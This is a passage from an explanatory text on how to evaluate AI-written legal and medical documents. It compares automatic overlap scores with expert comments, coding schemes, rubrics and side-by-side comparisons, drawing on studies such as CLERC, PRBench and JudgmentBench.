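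Rolshoven and colleagues found a similar pattern in Switzerland. They trained Qwen2.5 14B on tens of thousands of official headnotes and compared it with larger general models given one example. The trained model scored highest on BLEU, BERTScore and ROUGE-L, but a language model used as a grader gave it 31 points out of 100, against 42 for DeepSeek R1 and 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The grader's scores were a weak guide to the lawyers' views of single headnotes, so they don't prove that the trained model wrote worse ones. Still, in both studies a model trained on the reference texts did best on BERTScore without producing the best writing.

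Averaging a score over many texts cancels out random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias toward systems that have picked up the house style of the reference texts. A developer who picks systems by such a score will tend to choose ones that sound like the reference.

### High overlap and stray citations

*CLERC* (Hou, Weller and colleagues, 2024) tested how well four models write legal analysis. The researchers cut off US federal judgments before a paragraph of analysis and had each model write the missing paragraph, using the preceding text and passages from the cases that the judge went on to cite. They then compared 1,000 paragraphs per model with the originals.

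GPT-4o had the highest ROUGE scores but also the highest share of stray citations, at 6.4% compared with 4.3% to 5.3% for the other models. A stray citation refers to a case that appeared neither in the original paragraph nor earlier in the judgment. Hou and colleagues count these as hallucinations, although a real and relevant case that the judge did not cite would also count.

GPT-4o had the best ROUGE score and also reproduced 90% of the citations it should have made, compared with 63% for the next best model, so it would be wrong to conclude that it was the worst model. A lawyer might well prefer its drafts and check the citations, but would have to know that checking was necessary, which the ROUGE score does not show.

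A second test, in which the models were not given the cited cases, shows this more clearly. GPT-4o and Llama 3 had nearly the same overlap scores on ROUGE-1 (19.9 and 18.7 out of 100), but 71% of GPT-4o's citations were stray, compared with 7% of Llama 3's. Lawyers have been sanctioned for this fault. Llama 3's paragraphs were still not good, because it too hardly ever found the right cases.

### What programs check well

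Programs are much more useful for checking questions that have a definite answer. The best example is looking up every citation in a brief to see whether the case exists, which the lawyers in *Lacey* failed to do. Even this step needs some supervision. Hou and colleagues checked 1,000 sentences by hand and found that their software had correctly identified and removed 87.8% of those with citations. A tool should therefore flag any apparent citation it can't parse.

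Given a list of the cases an answer should cite, a program can count how many of them appear in the answer, but it can't check whether they support the point. In one judgment that Hou and colleagues discuss, the judge cited *Kayes v. Pacific Lumber* for the point that corporate officers are not exempt from liability as fiduciaries. Llama 3 cited the same page of the same case after a sentence that only defined "fiduciary", a term the judgment had already defined. The citation counted as correct even though the paragraph was missing its argument.

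A program can also check quotations by searching the decision for the quoted words, though it can raise false alarms when a lawyer has properly shortened a quotation or scanning has garbled the source. The program must also distinguish the majority opinion from concurrences and dissents. *CLERC*, for instance, joins them into one document, so a search there would confirm a quotation from a dissent even if a brief wrongly presented it as the court's holding.

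The third good use of automatic scores is marking closed questions. If the question is how many days the tenant has, a program can accept "30" and "thirty" and reject everything else. The list of accepted answers takes care to compile. Papineni and colleagues tried scoring translations by whether names and similar details matched a reference exactly. Even professional translators matched each other on only about 80% of these details for French and Spanish, and about 60% for Arabic and Chinese. An exact match is good evidence that a detail is right, but a mismatch may be only a different spelling.

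Overlap scores and BERTScore are modestly useful for detecting malfunctions. In the Swiss study, four of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's outputs got extremely low BERTScores because they were empty. Its average was still low after the researchers corrected for this, probably because the model tended to wrap its headnotes in a data format that nobody had requested. Neither fault concerns law, and a person would notice both immediately, but nobody checks thousands of outputs after every software update. A sudden drop in the score is a good reason to open a few of them.

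## What experts add when they give reasons

An expert who reads an AI-written memo can give it a score, such as 6 out of 10, or explain her reasons in a qualitative assessment. Scores are quick to collect and easy to average. But a memo that cites a repealed statute and one that puts a sound answer after four pages of background can both get a 6, even though they need different corrections.

### What a score leaves out

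Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, collected both. Seven legal experts from a Japanese law faculty graded 189 answers to questions from the written part of the bar exam. The answers came from GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, all now old models, and averaged 25.6 out of 100. Some prompts contained sample answers, and others added the text of the relevant statutes. Adding the statutes raised Claude 3 Opus's average from 30.4 to 37.1 but raised the other two models' averages by only about a point.

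The graders' optional comments give some idea of what improved, which the scores don't show. Among the answers with comments, complaints about missing or wrong statutes fell from 11 of 32 to 6 of 36 when the prompt included the statutes. Complaints about weak application of the law to the facts hardly changed (10 of 32 and 10 of 36). The numbers are small, so chance may explain part of the drop in complaints about statutes. Still, the comments suggest that a better statute search would leave the problem of weak application largely unsolved.

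Reasons can also show why an error matters. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 rewrote psychiatrists' notes in plain language for patients. It changed "No suicidality" to say that the patient does not express any suicidal thoughts. To a psychiatrist, the original also rules out suicidal intentions and behaviour, so the rewrite dropped part of a safety assessment, which most lay readers would probably not notice.

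Experts' comments sometimes explain a low mark. In *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues (2026) had ten primary care physicians rate 120 pairs of discharge reports, one by the hospital doctor and one by an AI tool. The AI reports scored higher overall (8.14 against 7.30 out of 10) but lower on allergies (2.46 against 2.69 out of 3). The lower score alone could have meant a missing allergy or just a messy layout, but according to the comments, the tool used stock phrases that did not make clear whether anyone had checked that the patient had no allergies. The remedy is to take this information from a verified field in the patient's record or flag it for a doctor to confirm.

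### How comments become data

A large set of comments is hard to use until someone sorts it. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of how to do this. Ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tested a tool that summarises a patient's notes. The tool ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are a poor guide to current tools, but the method still applies.

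The first choice is which texts to read. A deliberately varied selection usually reveals more kinds of error than a random one, which may consist mostly of routine cases. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues, for example, picked 63 notes, some short and some detailed, by 19 psychiatrists, including residents and senior doctors. However, the share of errors in such a selection is a poor guide to how common they are in general.

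Reviewers need to know the field and, ideally, the facts. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged AI answers to questions about papers they had written themselves. The legal equivalent is a lawyer who already knows the case file.

The physicians in San Diego marked each summary as positive or negative and could add a comment. They commented on 147 of the 208 summaries. Written comments take little time, but they contain only what the reviewer bothers to write down. The alternative is thinking aloud, where a researcher records what the reviewer says she notices as she reads. This takes longer, but it also captures doubts that she later dismisses and shows which passages she skips. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did something similar in the second half of their study, when they watched ten scientists at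 work and interviewed them.

Next comes coding, which means attaching a short label, or code, to each passage of a comment. Two physicians who specialise in medical informatics first coded the San Diego comments with labels of their own. They then merged their labels into a common set of 11 and each coded everything again independently. The second round produced 221 coded passages:

| Code | Count | Example |
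|---|---|---|
| Positive (accurate, relevant) | 71 | A good summary of a complex patient |
| Missing information | 46 | Left out that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant |
| Technical limits | 27 | Only two notes fitted into the tool |
| Formatting | 23 | A long medication list written as prose |
| Confusing | 20 | A sudden jump from migraines to a routine check-up |
| Irrelevant | 17 | Bunions and chicken pox in a summary about a colonoscopy |
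| Too long | 6 | Five sentences where two would do |
| Invented or wrong | 5 | "Severe" heart valve disease became "moderate" |
| Slow | 3 | 35 seconds to produce a summary |
| Redundant | 2 | The same drug reaction twice |
| Bias | 1 | Left out a premenstrual disorder despite changes to the patient's medication |

In their comments, physicians also criticized some of the summaries they had marked as positive. The last row shows a fault that a form might well have omitted. The physician who noticed it wondered whether the tool tended to overlook women's symptoms. One case isn't enough to show that it does, but it gives the hospital a specific pattern to check for.

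The codes need a codebook, a document that defines each code and its limits. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues, for instance, define an attribution error as a change that assigns an action or quality to the wrong person, and they explain how it differs from a clinical misinterpretation. Definitions that seem clear tend to be hard to apply to real texts, so coders revise them. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, a study of human-rights rulings, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) had four legal experts label three decisions independently, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the guidelines. The experts repeated this in three more rounds, with four, two and then three new decisions, before the guidelines were final.

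A second coder shows whether other people can apply the codebook. Kahl and colleagues report a kappa of 0.64. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), which covers AI answers about Vietnamese legal texts, reports 0.72 for law students who sorted the errors in 480 outputs into nine categories. The students settled their differences in a group session, which gives a clean final table. The original disagreements are still worth keeping because they show which categories are hard to tell apart.

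Coders usually stop when new material adds no new category, a point known as saturation. Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues treated their coding as saturated when a full pass through the remaining comments produced no new themes. This rule is sensible for common faults but weak for rare ones. If a fault occurs in one memo in a hundred, there is a 74% chance that none of 30 randomly chosen memos will contain it (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74).

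The counts don't show how serious a fault is, as with the law students' reports on drafting with chatbots. In San Diego, 23 comments were about formatting and only five were about invented or wrong information, but one of those five concerned a summary that understated a serious heart condition. Severity therefore needs its own rating. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a study of tools that write up consultations, uses a quality score of up to 50 points and a separate "Impact Score" for the severity of errors.

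### Three lawyers and one memo

Here is how this might work for a legal text. A café owner rents her premises, and the landlord has not repaired a leaking roof. She emails a law firm to ask what she can do. An AI tool gets her email and the lease and writes a memo, which says that she can move out at once and will owe no more rent. Three lawyers score the memo out of 10 and comment on it:

- Lawyer A (4 points): "Clearly written. But under clause 12 the landlord has 60 days to repair after written notice, and she hasn't given notice. If she leaves now, she is the one in breach. The main case is about a flat, so it may not apply to a café."
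- Lawyer B (3 points): "Nothing on the notice clause. She could be liable for the rest of the lease. The whole first page is legal history."
- Lawyer C (7 points): "Well organised. But her email says she wants to stay and have the roof fixed. The memo answers a question she didn't ask."

A developer can tell from the average score of 4.7 that something is wrong, but not what. A coder gets more out of the comments by splitting them into single points. Two of these are praise for the writing and five are criticisms. Lawyers A and B make the same criticism of the notice clause, so there are four separate errors.

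The coder then rates each error on a scale fixed in advance. A 3 means the client could suffer serious harm if she follows the memo, a 2 means a lawyer must correct the error before sending the memo, and a 1 means the error only wastes the reader's time.

| Error | Kind | Raised by | Severity | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the notice clause | Missing condition | A, B | 3 | The tool overlooked clause 12 or did not see that it applied |
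| Relies on a case about a flat | Unsuitable authority | A | 2 | The search did not separate homes from business premises |
| Assumes that she wants to leave | Misread request | C | 2 | The tool ignored part of the email |
| Opens with a page of history | Irrelevant material | B | 1 | The prompt set no limit on background |

The mistake about the notice clause is a cardinal error, so the memo fails however well it reads. A second coder might object that the misread request also deserves a 3, since a client who followed the memo would give up a café she wanted to keep. The coders could settle this by adding a rule to the codebook to rate each error as if the others had been corrected. Under that rule, the misread request would stay at 2, because a client who read a correct explanation of the notice period would probably notice that the memo answered the wrong question and ask again.

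The comments also help interpret the scores. Lawyer C's comment suggests that she gave the memo a 7 because she overlooked the notice clause, not because she is a generous grader. She was also the only one to notice that the memo answered the wrong question, so it would be a mistake to discard her review as an outlier.

The last column contains guesses, which the developer can test. If the developer gives the tool only clause 12 and it explains the notice period correctly, it probably missed the clause in the full lease. If it still says that she can leave at once, a better search of the lease will not help.

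### Near-verbatim matches in a tool for judges

An expert's reasons can also show that a score rewards the wrong thing. *What the Scores Miss* (2026), an anonymous conference paper, describes a drafting tool for UK judges that retrieves sentences from past judgments and does not write any text. When the judge presses a key, the tool takes the last 100 characters of the draft and finds the most similar sentences in about 4,000 judgments of the UK Supreme Court and the Upper Tribunal, ranked by cosine similarity. The judge is hoping for an analogy, a past case whose reasoning helps with the new one.

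The team built four versions. Each added different information to the stored sentences before computing their embeddings:

| Version | Added information | Average similarity | Expert's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sentence's role, such as facts or reasoning | 0.6489 | 3rd |
| 2 | Case name, year and judge | 0.6689 | 2nd |
| 3 | A summary of the whole case | 0.5751 | 4th |
| 4 | Role, plus case name, year and judge | 0.6542 | 1st |

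The team ran eight test texts through each version and took ten suggestions per text, or 320 in all. They graded each suggestion on whether it offered a real legal analogy. They had written the rubric with an expert in Irish and UK common law, who then reviewed and corrected the grades.

Suggestions with a similarity of at least 0.85 often repeated the input sentence almost word for word. They are near-perfect results when measured by similarity, but they give the judge no new analogy. They can also mislead her. If five courts quoted the same passage from a landmark case, the tool may return five nearly identical sentences, and she may think the courts reached the same view independently when she has found only one example. The repetition shows that the passage carries authority, but that is different from independent agreement. The tool may also return a sentence from one of her own earlier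 judgments.

The expert's ranking and the ranking by average similarity put the same versions third and fourth and swap only the top two, whose averages are 0.0147 apart. A developer who relied on similarity alone would have picked the expert's second choice. The expert preferred Version 4 because it had the most genuine analogies among the first three suggestions, which users look at first. Average similarity does not show this. The analysis also led to a recommendation to detect and label near-verbatim matches.

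The evidence is limited, since it comes from only one expert, who corrected grades the team had already assigned. People who check someone else's grades tend to leave the plausible ones alone, so an independent lawyer might have graded differently. The expert had also helped write the rubric and supplied 20 of the cases in the collection. Nobody has yet tested whether near-verbatim matches mislead judges. The team plans to have judges and law clerks think aloud during two ten-minute drafting tasks, one with the tool and one with an ordinary text editor.

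### Explanations that lawyers could not use

Namazov and colleagues found a much wider gap between automatic measures and a legal expert's assessment. They trained a small language model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two techniques, MaRC and ISR, to extract rationales, the snippets of a case text that supposedly led to the prediction. If the snippets contained good legal grounds, a lawyer could check whether the model was right for the right reasons.

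One automatic measure is how far the model keeps its prediction when given only the snippets, and the other is how much its confidence drops without them. MaRC scored 0.61 and 0.78, well above the 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen snippets. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, a smaller lead over the random snippets.

A legal expert then read only the snippets from ten cases and judged whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred. MaRC's snippets failed both tests in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's failed both in nine.

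The expert's comments explain why. Many snippets were unreadable, with nouns but no verbs, dates cut in half, or sentences that broke off just before the key term. The expert described one set from a property case as "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all." A second expert, selecting passages from the same ten cases by hand, chose whole paragraphs or long continuous parts of them. These passages had fewer words in total than MaRC's snippets but formed a coherent account.

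Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons for predicting violations differ substantially from those of legal experts. The comments support a narrower conclusion, because a snippet like "stated that, based" contains no legal reason. The model may have relied on poor grounds, or the technique may have broken up good ones, and a lawyer who sees only the fragments can't tell which. The automatic measures don't contradict the expert, since words can influence a model's prediction without making sense to a reader.

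One person made the final judgments on ten cases, all involving violations. Namazov and colleagues say the number was small because the expert work cost thousands of euros. The result also provides little evidence about explanations from current chatbots, which write in full sentences and would need a different test.

### True criticisms that miss the point

The largest of these studies, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), had 45 scientists judge peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' own reviewers wrote some of the reviews, and AI agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the others. The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms. For each one, a scientist decided whether it was correct, then whether it was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given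 enough evidence. The judging took 469 hours.

On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper met all three standards, compared with 48.2% for the paper's best-rated human reviewer. Its criticisms were correct less often (86.2% against 92.3%), but the correct ones tended to be more significant. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have helped them because they could leave out weaker ones.

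The scientists identified a specific strength or weakness of the AI reviews in 392 comments, which the researchers coded into 16 types of weakness and six types of strength. The most common weakness, with 54 comments, was ignorance of what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2's review of a particle physics paper included the criticism that the paper did not publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but explained that CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps them internally and does not expect authors to share them. A legal memo could contain the same kind of mistake, such as a warning that a contract lacks a clause that nobody in the trade uses.

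Another 37 comments were about criticisms that wrongly said something was missing from the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, and the scientist replied with the line numbers of the correction. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the agents, which often summarise earlier material when they run out of room. This explanation is plausible, but the comments show only that the missing material was in the paper.

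The two weaknesses need different fixes. An agent that wrongly reports a gap could search the paper again before making the claim, but it can't learn what particle physicists expect of each other by searching the paper.

Experts also pointed out strengths. In 28 comments, they praised the AI reviewers for checking a paper's claims against its computer code. One scientist was impressed and admitted to rarely doing this because it takes so long.

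### Anecdotes, cost and the coder's influence

A single comment is anecdotal, but it can prove that a tool is capable of a particular mistake. If one summary turns "severe" into "moderate", a hospital would want to know about it after the first case. Comments are a poor basis for estimating how often a mistake happens, because reviewers choose when to write them. Choi and colleagues had comments on only 104 of their 189 answers. Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues did not count how often each theme came up, and instead ordered the themes by the coders' impression of how common they were.

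Experts' comments are best used to find out what to count, which can then be counted properly. In 28 comments collected by Kim and colleagues, scientists complained that the three AI reviewers kept making the same points. The researchers used the scientists' remarks about overlap to define when two criticisms are the same, then had a model compare all the reviewers' criticisms in pairs. Criticisms from two AI reviewers matched about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. A law firm could do the same with a missing notice clause by checking a new set of lease memos for that omission or by adding it to a rubric.

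The time experts need is a harder problem to solve. In the peer review study, they spent 469 hours on 109 readings of a paper and its reviews, or about 4.3 hours per reading. Discovering flaws takes fewer texts than counting them, and writing comments adds little time when experts are already testing a tool, as the San Diego physicians were before its launch.

Language models can take over some of the work, with mixed results. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) describes a model that reads faulty answers and writes a report on the types of error. In one sample report, the largest group was 13 answers that differed from the reference answer only in wording or format, a useful finding because it means the marking was at fault. But the report's main categories describe ways of departing from a reference answer, so this approach may miss faults that whoever wrote the reference did not think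 of.

Models can also do the coding, but *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) reports that a model applied several codes too often, even though it had agreed well with human coders on a test set. A researcher checked 60 passages per code and found that the model often confused talking about a criterion with applying it. A model coding legal comments might similarly file "I checked for invented cases and found none" under invented cases.

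The results depend on who codes the answers. In an example from Martin-Boyle and colleagues, a scientist and a software developer coded the same AI answer about testing a microphone array. The answer left out the main early test. The developer's codes were "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing". The scientist also coded the answer as incomplete but, knowing the order of the tests, added a code for a chronological error.

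A published codebook lets outsiders see and dispute such choices, and independent double coding shows how much the coding depends on the individual coder. The three psychiatrists who coded the rewritten notes reached 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, which they acknowledge is below the usual minimum of 0.67. They had also refined the prompt that produced the notes, so they were partly judging their own work. Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues avoided this by using two coders who had no part in designing the AI tool. But double coding can't reveal what both coders miss. Two developers might have agreed perfectly that the microphone answer "lacks detail", so at least one coder should come from the field.

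A finished list of errors also affects what reviewers notice. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues showed theirs to the ten scientists, it seemed to help them spot problems they had overlooked, especially subtle fabrications and wrong citations. Lawyer C might have caught the notice clause on a second reading if she had been given a list that included conditions the client must meet. But if she had started with that list, she might never have mentioned that the client wanted to stay. It therefore makes sense to collect unprompted comments first and hand out the list afterwards.

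## Scoring against a rubric and comparing answers side by side

Once experts have listed the errors in one batch of memos, a firm can turn the list into a rubric and score the next batch against it. The other common method is pairwise comparison, in which reviewers choose between two answers at a time and a program turns their choices into a ranking. This method doesn't require a list of errors.

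### Writing the criteria

Take the café owner with the leaking roof again. She wants to stay, and her lease gives the landlord 60 days to repair after written notice. Suppose the lease also forbids her to withhold rent. A rubric for memos on her case might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that the landlord has 60 days to repair after written notice | +10 |
| Advises her to send written notice now | +8 |
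| Explains what she can do if the roof still leaks after 60 days | +6 |
| Relies on authority about business premises | +4 |
| Gives the advice before the legal background | +2 |
| Says that she may stop paying rent in the meantime | −10 |

The reviewer answers yes or no to each item. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, which here come to 30. A memo that meets the first five criteria gets 100%, or 67% if it also tells her to stop paying rent.

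The points follow the scale that Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) used in *PRBench*, a set of 1,100 legal and financial tasks. Items worth 8 to 10 points are essential, items worth 4 to 7 make an answer better, and items worth 1 to 3 are nice to have. Negative points use the same ranges, with the largest deductions for errors that make the answer invalid or harmful. The experts chose the level first and then the number, to make the weights more consistent.

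They also had to follow drafting rules. Each criterion should test one thing, no mistake should lose points under two criteria, and most readers should agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. Each criterion should also contain everything the grader needs to know, so "states the correct repair period" is worse than "says that the landlord has 60 days". These rules are harder to follow than they look. The first two criteria in the table break the second rule, because a memo that overlooks the notice clause would miss both and lose 18 points for one mistake.

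A sound rubric can still be hard to apply consistently. Independent experts who reviewed the finished rubrics agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. But when two experts used the rubrics to grade the same answers to 101 tasks, their kappa was only 0.589.

Most of the criteria in the table are task-specific, meaning they apply only to this lease. "Gives the advice before the legal background" is general, because it would suit almost any memo. Many rubrics mix the two kinds. The medical test *ClinConsensus* (2026) has 30 criteria per case, and a larger share of them are task-specific in complex cases than in simple ones. *LexRubric* (2026), a set of Chinese legal questions, also uses both kinds.

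General criteria take less work because they can be reused, but they can score a fluent answer too highly. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PLAWBENCH*, a set of 850 Chinese legal tasks. A couple divorced on paper to qualify to buy a home, kept living together and later disputed lottery winnings. Without a rubric, a model grader gave one answer 76.5 of 80 points. With a rubric written for the case, the same answer got 49. It reached the right result but earned only 5 of the 20 points for statutes, and it challenged a receipt as fraudulent without considering whether there had been a serious mistake. This is one hand-picked answer, but it shows what a grader can overlook without a rubric.

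Experts also seem to prefer rubrics adapted to their field. In *SurveyLens* (2026), a test of AI-written literature surveys, they chose such rubrics in 85.3% of 252 judgments, compared with the third expected by chance. This preference doesn't prove that they grade better with those rubrics.

Legal rubrics should give much of the credit to the reasoning. Shi and colleagues give reasoning more weight than the conclusion and award the points only if the steps come in a logical order. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, law differs from other fields in this respect because a legal rubric has to let readers check how an answer reached its result.

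Preparing each task in the Chinese set took about three hours of expert time. *LexRubric* had three experts work on each question in turn and paid each of them $44 to $74, for a total of roughly $130 to $220 per question.

### Yes or no, weights and penalties

Rubric writers usually prefer yes-or-no items because graders agree on them more often. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared them with a three-level scale that allowed partial credit. Agreement between human and model graders was about 0.73 with two levels and 0.54 with three, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Part of this gap arises because graders are more likely to agree by chance with two options than with three. Nagl adds that coarse labels raise agreement partly by discarding information. For example, a memo that explains half of the notice procedure gets the same "no" as one that never mentions it.

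The weights given to a rubric's criteria may matter less than the effort spent setting them would suggest. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) reports an experiment on rubrics for search results. When a model used the full rubric to choose between two sets of results, it made the same choice as people 79.3% of the time. Giving all criteria equal weight lowered this to 79.0%, while removing the negative criteria lowered it to 72.8%.

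But that experiment measures only which of two sets scores higher. When a firm has to accept or reject a single memo, the weights can decide the result. Suppose a memo on the café gives the wrong repair period but is otherwise fine. It scores 67% with the weights above and 80% if the five positive criteria count equally. *ClinConsensus* uses equal weights and acknowledges that they don't reflect how dangerous an error is.

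### When a correct answer skips a step

Rubrics work poorly when one step of an answer determines whether the next one arises. Nagl describes a case in which step A is worth 4 points and step B is worth 6. In a dispute between a builder and a customer, for example, step A might be whether they made a contract, and step B how much the builder owes for breaking it.

One candidate argues well that there was a contract, then gives a mediocre analysis of the damages. Another argues equally well that there was no contract, which is also defensible, and stops there because no damages can be due.

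| Candidate | Step A | Step B | Score out of 10 | Score out of the steps that arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a contract | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 70% | 70% |
| Finds no contract | 4 of 4 | does not arise | 40% | 100% |

Scored out of ten, the second candidate loses six points for leaving out a discussion that would have been wrong to include. Scoring out of four instead gives the same candidate full marks for a much shorter answer, which rewards anyone who picks the short route.

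There is no formula for this, so the examiner has to decide what the shorter path should contain and how many points it should carry. One option is to add steps to it. If there was no contract, the candidate might have to discuss whether the customer must still pay for work already done, which could carry the other 6 points. German exams sometimes ask for a *Hilfsgutachten*, an auxiliary opinion on what would follow if the earlier step had gone the other way. People who write tasks for AI systems can do the same by asking for the damages in case a court does find a contract. This is a realistic request because litigators routinely argue in the alternative.

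A missing step B can also be a fault. The candidate may have given a bad reason for finding no contract, or may have found one and forgotten the damages. A yes-or-no rubric records "no" in all of these cases. Nagl therefore wants graders to distinguish "not met" from "not applicable" and to record why a step is missing.

### From comparisons to a scale

A reviewer who compares two answers doesn't need to decide what either is worth in points. To combine many such choices, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a strength, θ. The probability that reviewers prefer answer i to answer j is:

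P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two equally strong answers each win half the time. If one answer wins 75% of the time, it wins three times for every loss, so the gap between the two strengths is ln 3, or about 1.10.

Gaps in strength add up, so if i beats j 75% of the time and j beats k 75% of the time, the gap between i and k is 2.20. That gap corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so i should beat k 90% of the time. A program can therefore place i and k on one scale, even if nobody has compared them directly, by finding the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices. If reviewers compare i with k and prefer i only 60% of the time, a single scale describes their preferences poorly. They may have chosen i over j for its research and j over k for its clarity.

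Only the differences between strengths are meaningful. Adding 5 to every strength doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers fix the total at an arbitrary value, usually zero. A 75% win rate could mean that an excellent memo beat a good one or that a useless memo beat a dangerous one. It also doesn't show whether every reviewer hesitated between the two memos or a quarter of them firmly preferred the one that lost.

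### Fifty-one lawyers use both methods

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods in JudgmentBench. They took 30 tasks from a test by the legal AI company Harvey, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation. Typical tasks are drafting a closing checklist or finding the weaknesses in an opponent's motion. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with points for good features and deductions for faults such as invented material.

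To compare the methods, the researchers needed answers whose ranking by quality they already knew. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels by telling it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six criteria: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. It wrote 50 versions for each task at each level. A transactional lawyer with over 30 years of experience considered the differences realistic.

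The 51 lawyers who judged the answers had between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. Eleven worked at two large US firms, and a data company recruited the rest. For each task, a lawyer got one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in three pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from task to task, so no lawyer used both on the same task.

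| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| How often the higher level won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For the rubric, the higher level won when it got the higher score, and a tie counted as half a win. The side-by-side comparisons did better than the rubric on every measure in the table.

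The rank correlations exaggerate the difference, though. With three levels and no ties, a rank correlation can take only four values: 1 for the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels swap places, −0.5 if the top level drops to the bottom or the bottom level rises to the top, and −1 for the reverse order. If 24 tasks were in the intended order and six had one swap, the average would be 0.9.

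These correlations also pool the judgments of about 17 lawyers per task. If 17 lawyers each independently pick the higher level 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time, so a nearly perfect ranking can come from people who are individually wrong in a third of cases. For a firm that asks one lawyer to choose between two memos, the relevant figure is 66.9%. The advantage of side-by-side comparison over the rubric is then 12.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 18.6.

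The rubric's criteria don't seem to capture the difference between the levels, so adding lawyers would help less. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on one positive criterion at a time, about three quarters of the results were ties. "Excellent" answers beat "good" ones in 13.3% of these comparisons and lost in 11.1%. Removing the deductions changed the order very little.

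### Length and artificial quality

A tie on a criterion can be correct. If an "excellent" and a "good" memo both mention the filing deadline, both deserve the point. The study counts a method as right when it agrees with the instructions given to Claude, but those instructions are an imperfect guide to legal quality. They also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real memos are more often deep but unclear, or precise but incomplete. A further experiment with such mixed answers found a similar gap between the methods, but GPT-5.4, not lawyers, graded the answers.

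Length is the biggest complication, because the higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the original pairs. Someone who always picked the longer answer would have scored almost perfectly. The lawyers scored only 66.9%, so they did not do that, but length could still have influenced them.

Twelve of them therefore came back for 300 more comparisons, each based on a pair they had judged before. The "excellent" answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one, which had been shorter, to be longer by about the same amount. The excellent answer had originally won 70.3% of the time on these pairs, and it won 43.7% after the change.

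To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else that mattered. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, then:

- before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. So length accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance, with a confidence interval from about 44% to 94%.

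That is not necessarily a bias, since a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one omits, and the rewritten answers may have gained useful analysis along with the extra words. Still, under the model, the excellent answers would win only 57.0% of the time if length were balanced. That is close to the rubric's 54.2%, although the rubric figure comes from different judgments and may also be partly affected by length.

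The short times suggest the same thing. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read 480 words in 1.92 minutes, but the two answers in a typical pair differed in length by about 595 words. The lawyers saw each answer in two pairs, so they didn't need to read both answers afresh every time, but many must have skimmed. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked experts to read three AI-written research reports in full before ranking them, and each set took 45 to 50 minutes.

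Lawyers with at least 20 years of practice preferred the higher level only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with three years or less. This difference may be due to chance, since there were only seven lawyers in the more experienced group and three in the other. Or senior lawyers may be less impressed by whatever Claude adds when it is told to be excellent.

Better rubrics might have closed some of the gap. The ones used ranged from 2 to 26 criteria, and Nagl points out that nobody had checked them against graded answers. The study is good evidence that lawyers compare answers faster than they score them and that they notice differences these rubrics missed, but much weaker evidence that those differences were in legal quality.

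Comparing answers also doesn't always save time. At the median times above, comparing all 36 pairs of nine answers to one task takes about 69 minutes, while scoring the nine answers takes about 43. But the Bradley-Terry model can work with fewer pairs, and the scoring time leaves out the hours needed to write the rubric. Comparisons will probably save time for a firm that tests two or three tools once, but a developer who tests a new version every week may be better off writing the rubric.

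### Better but still bad

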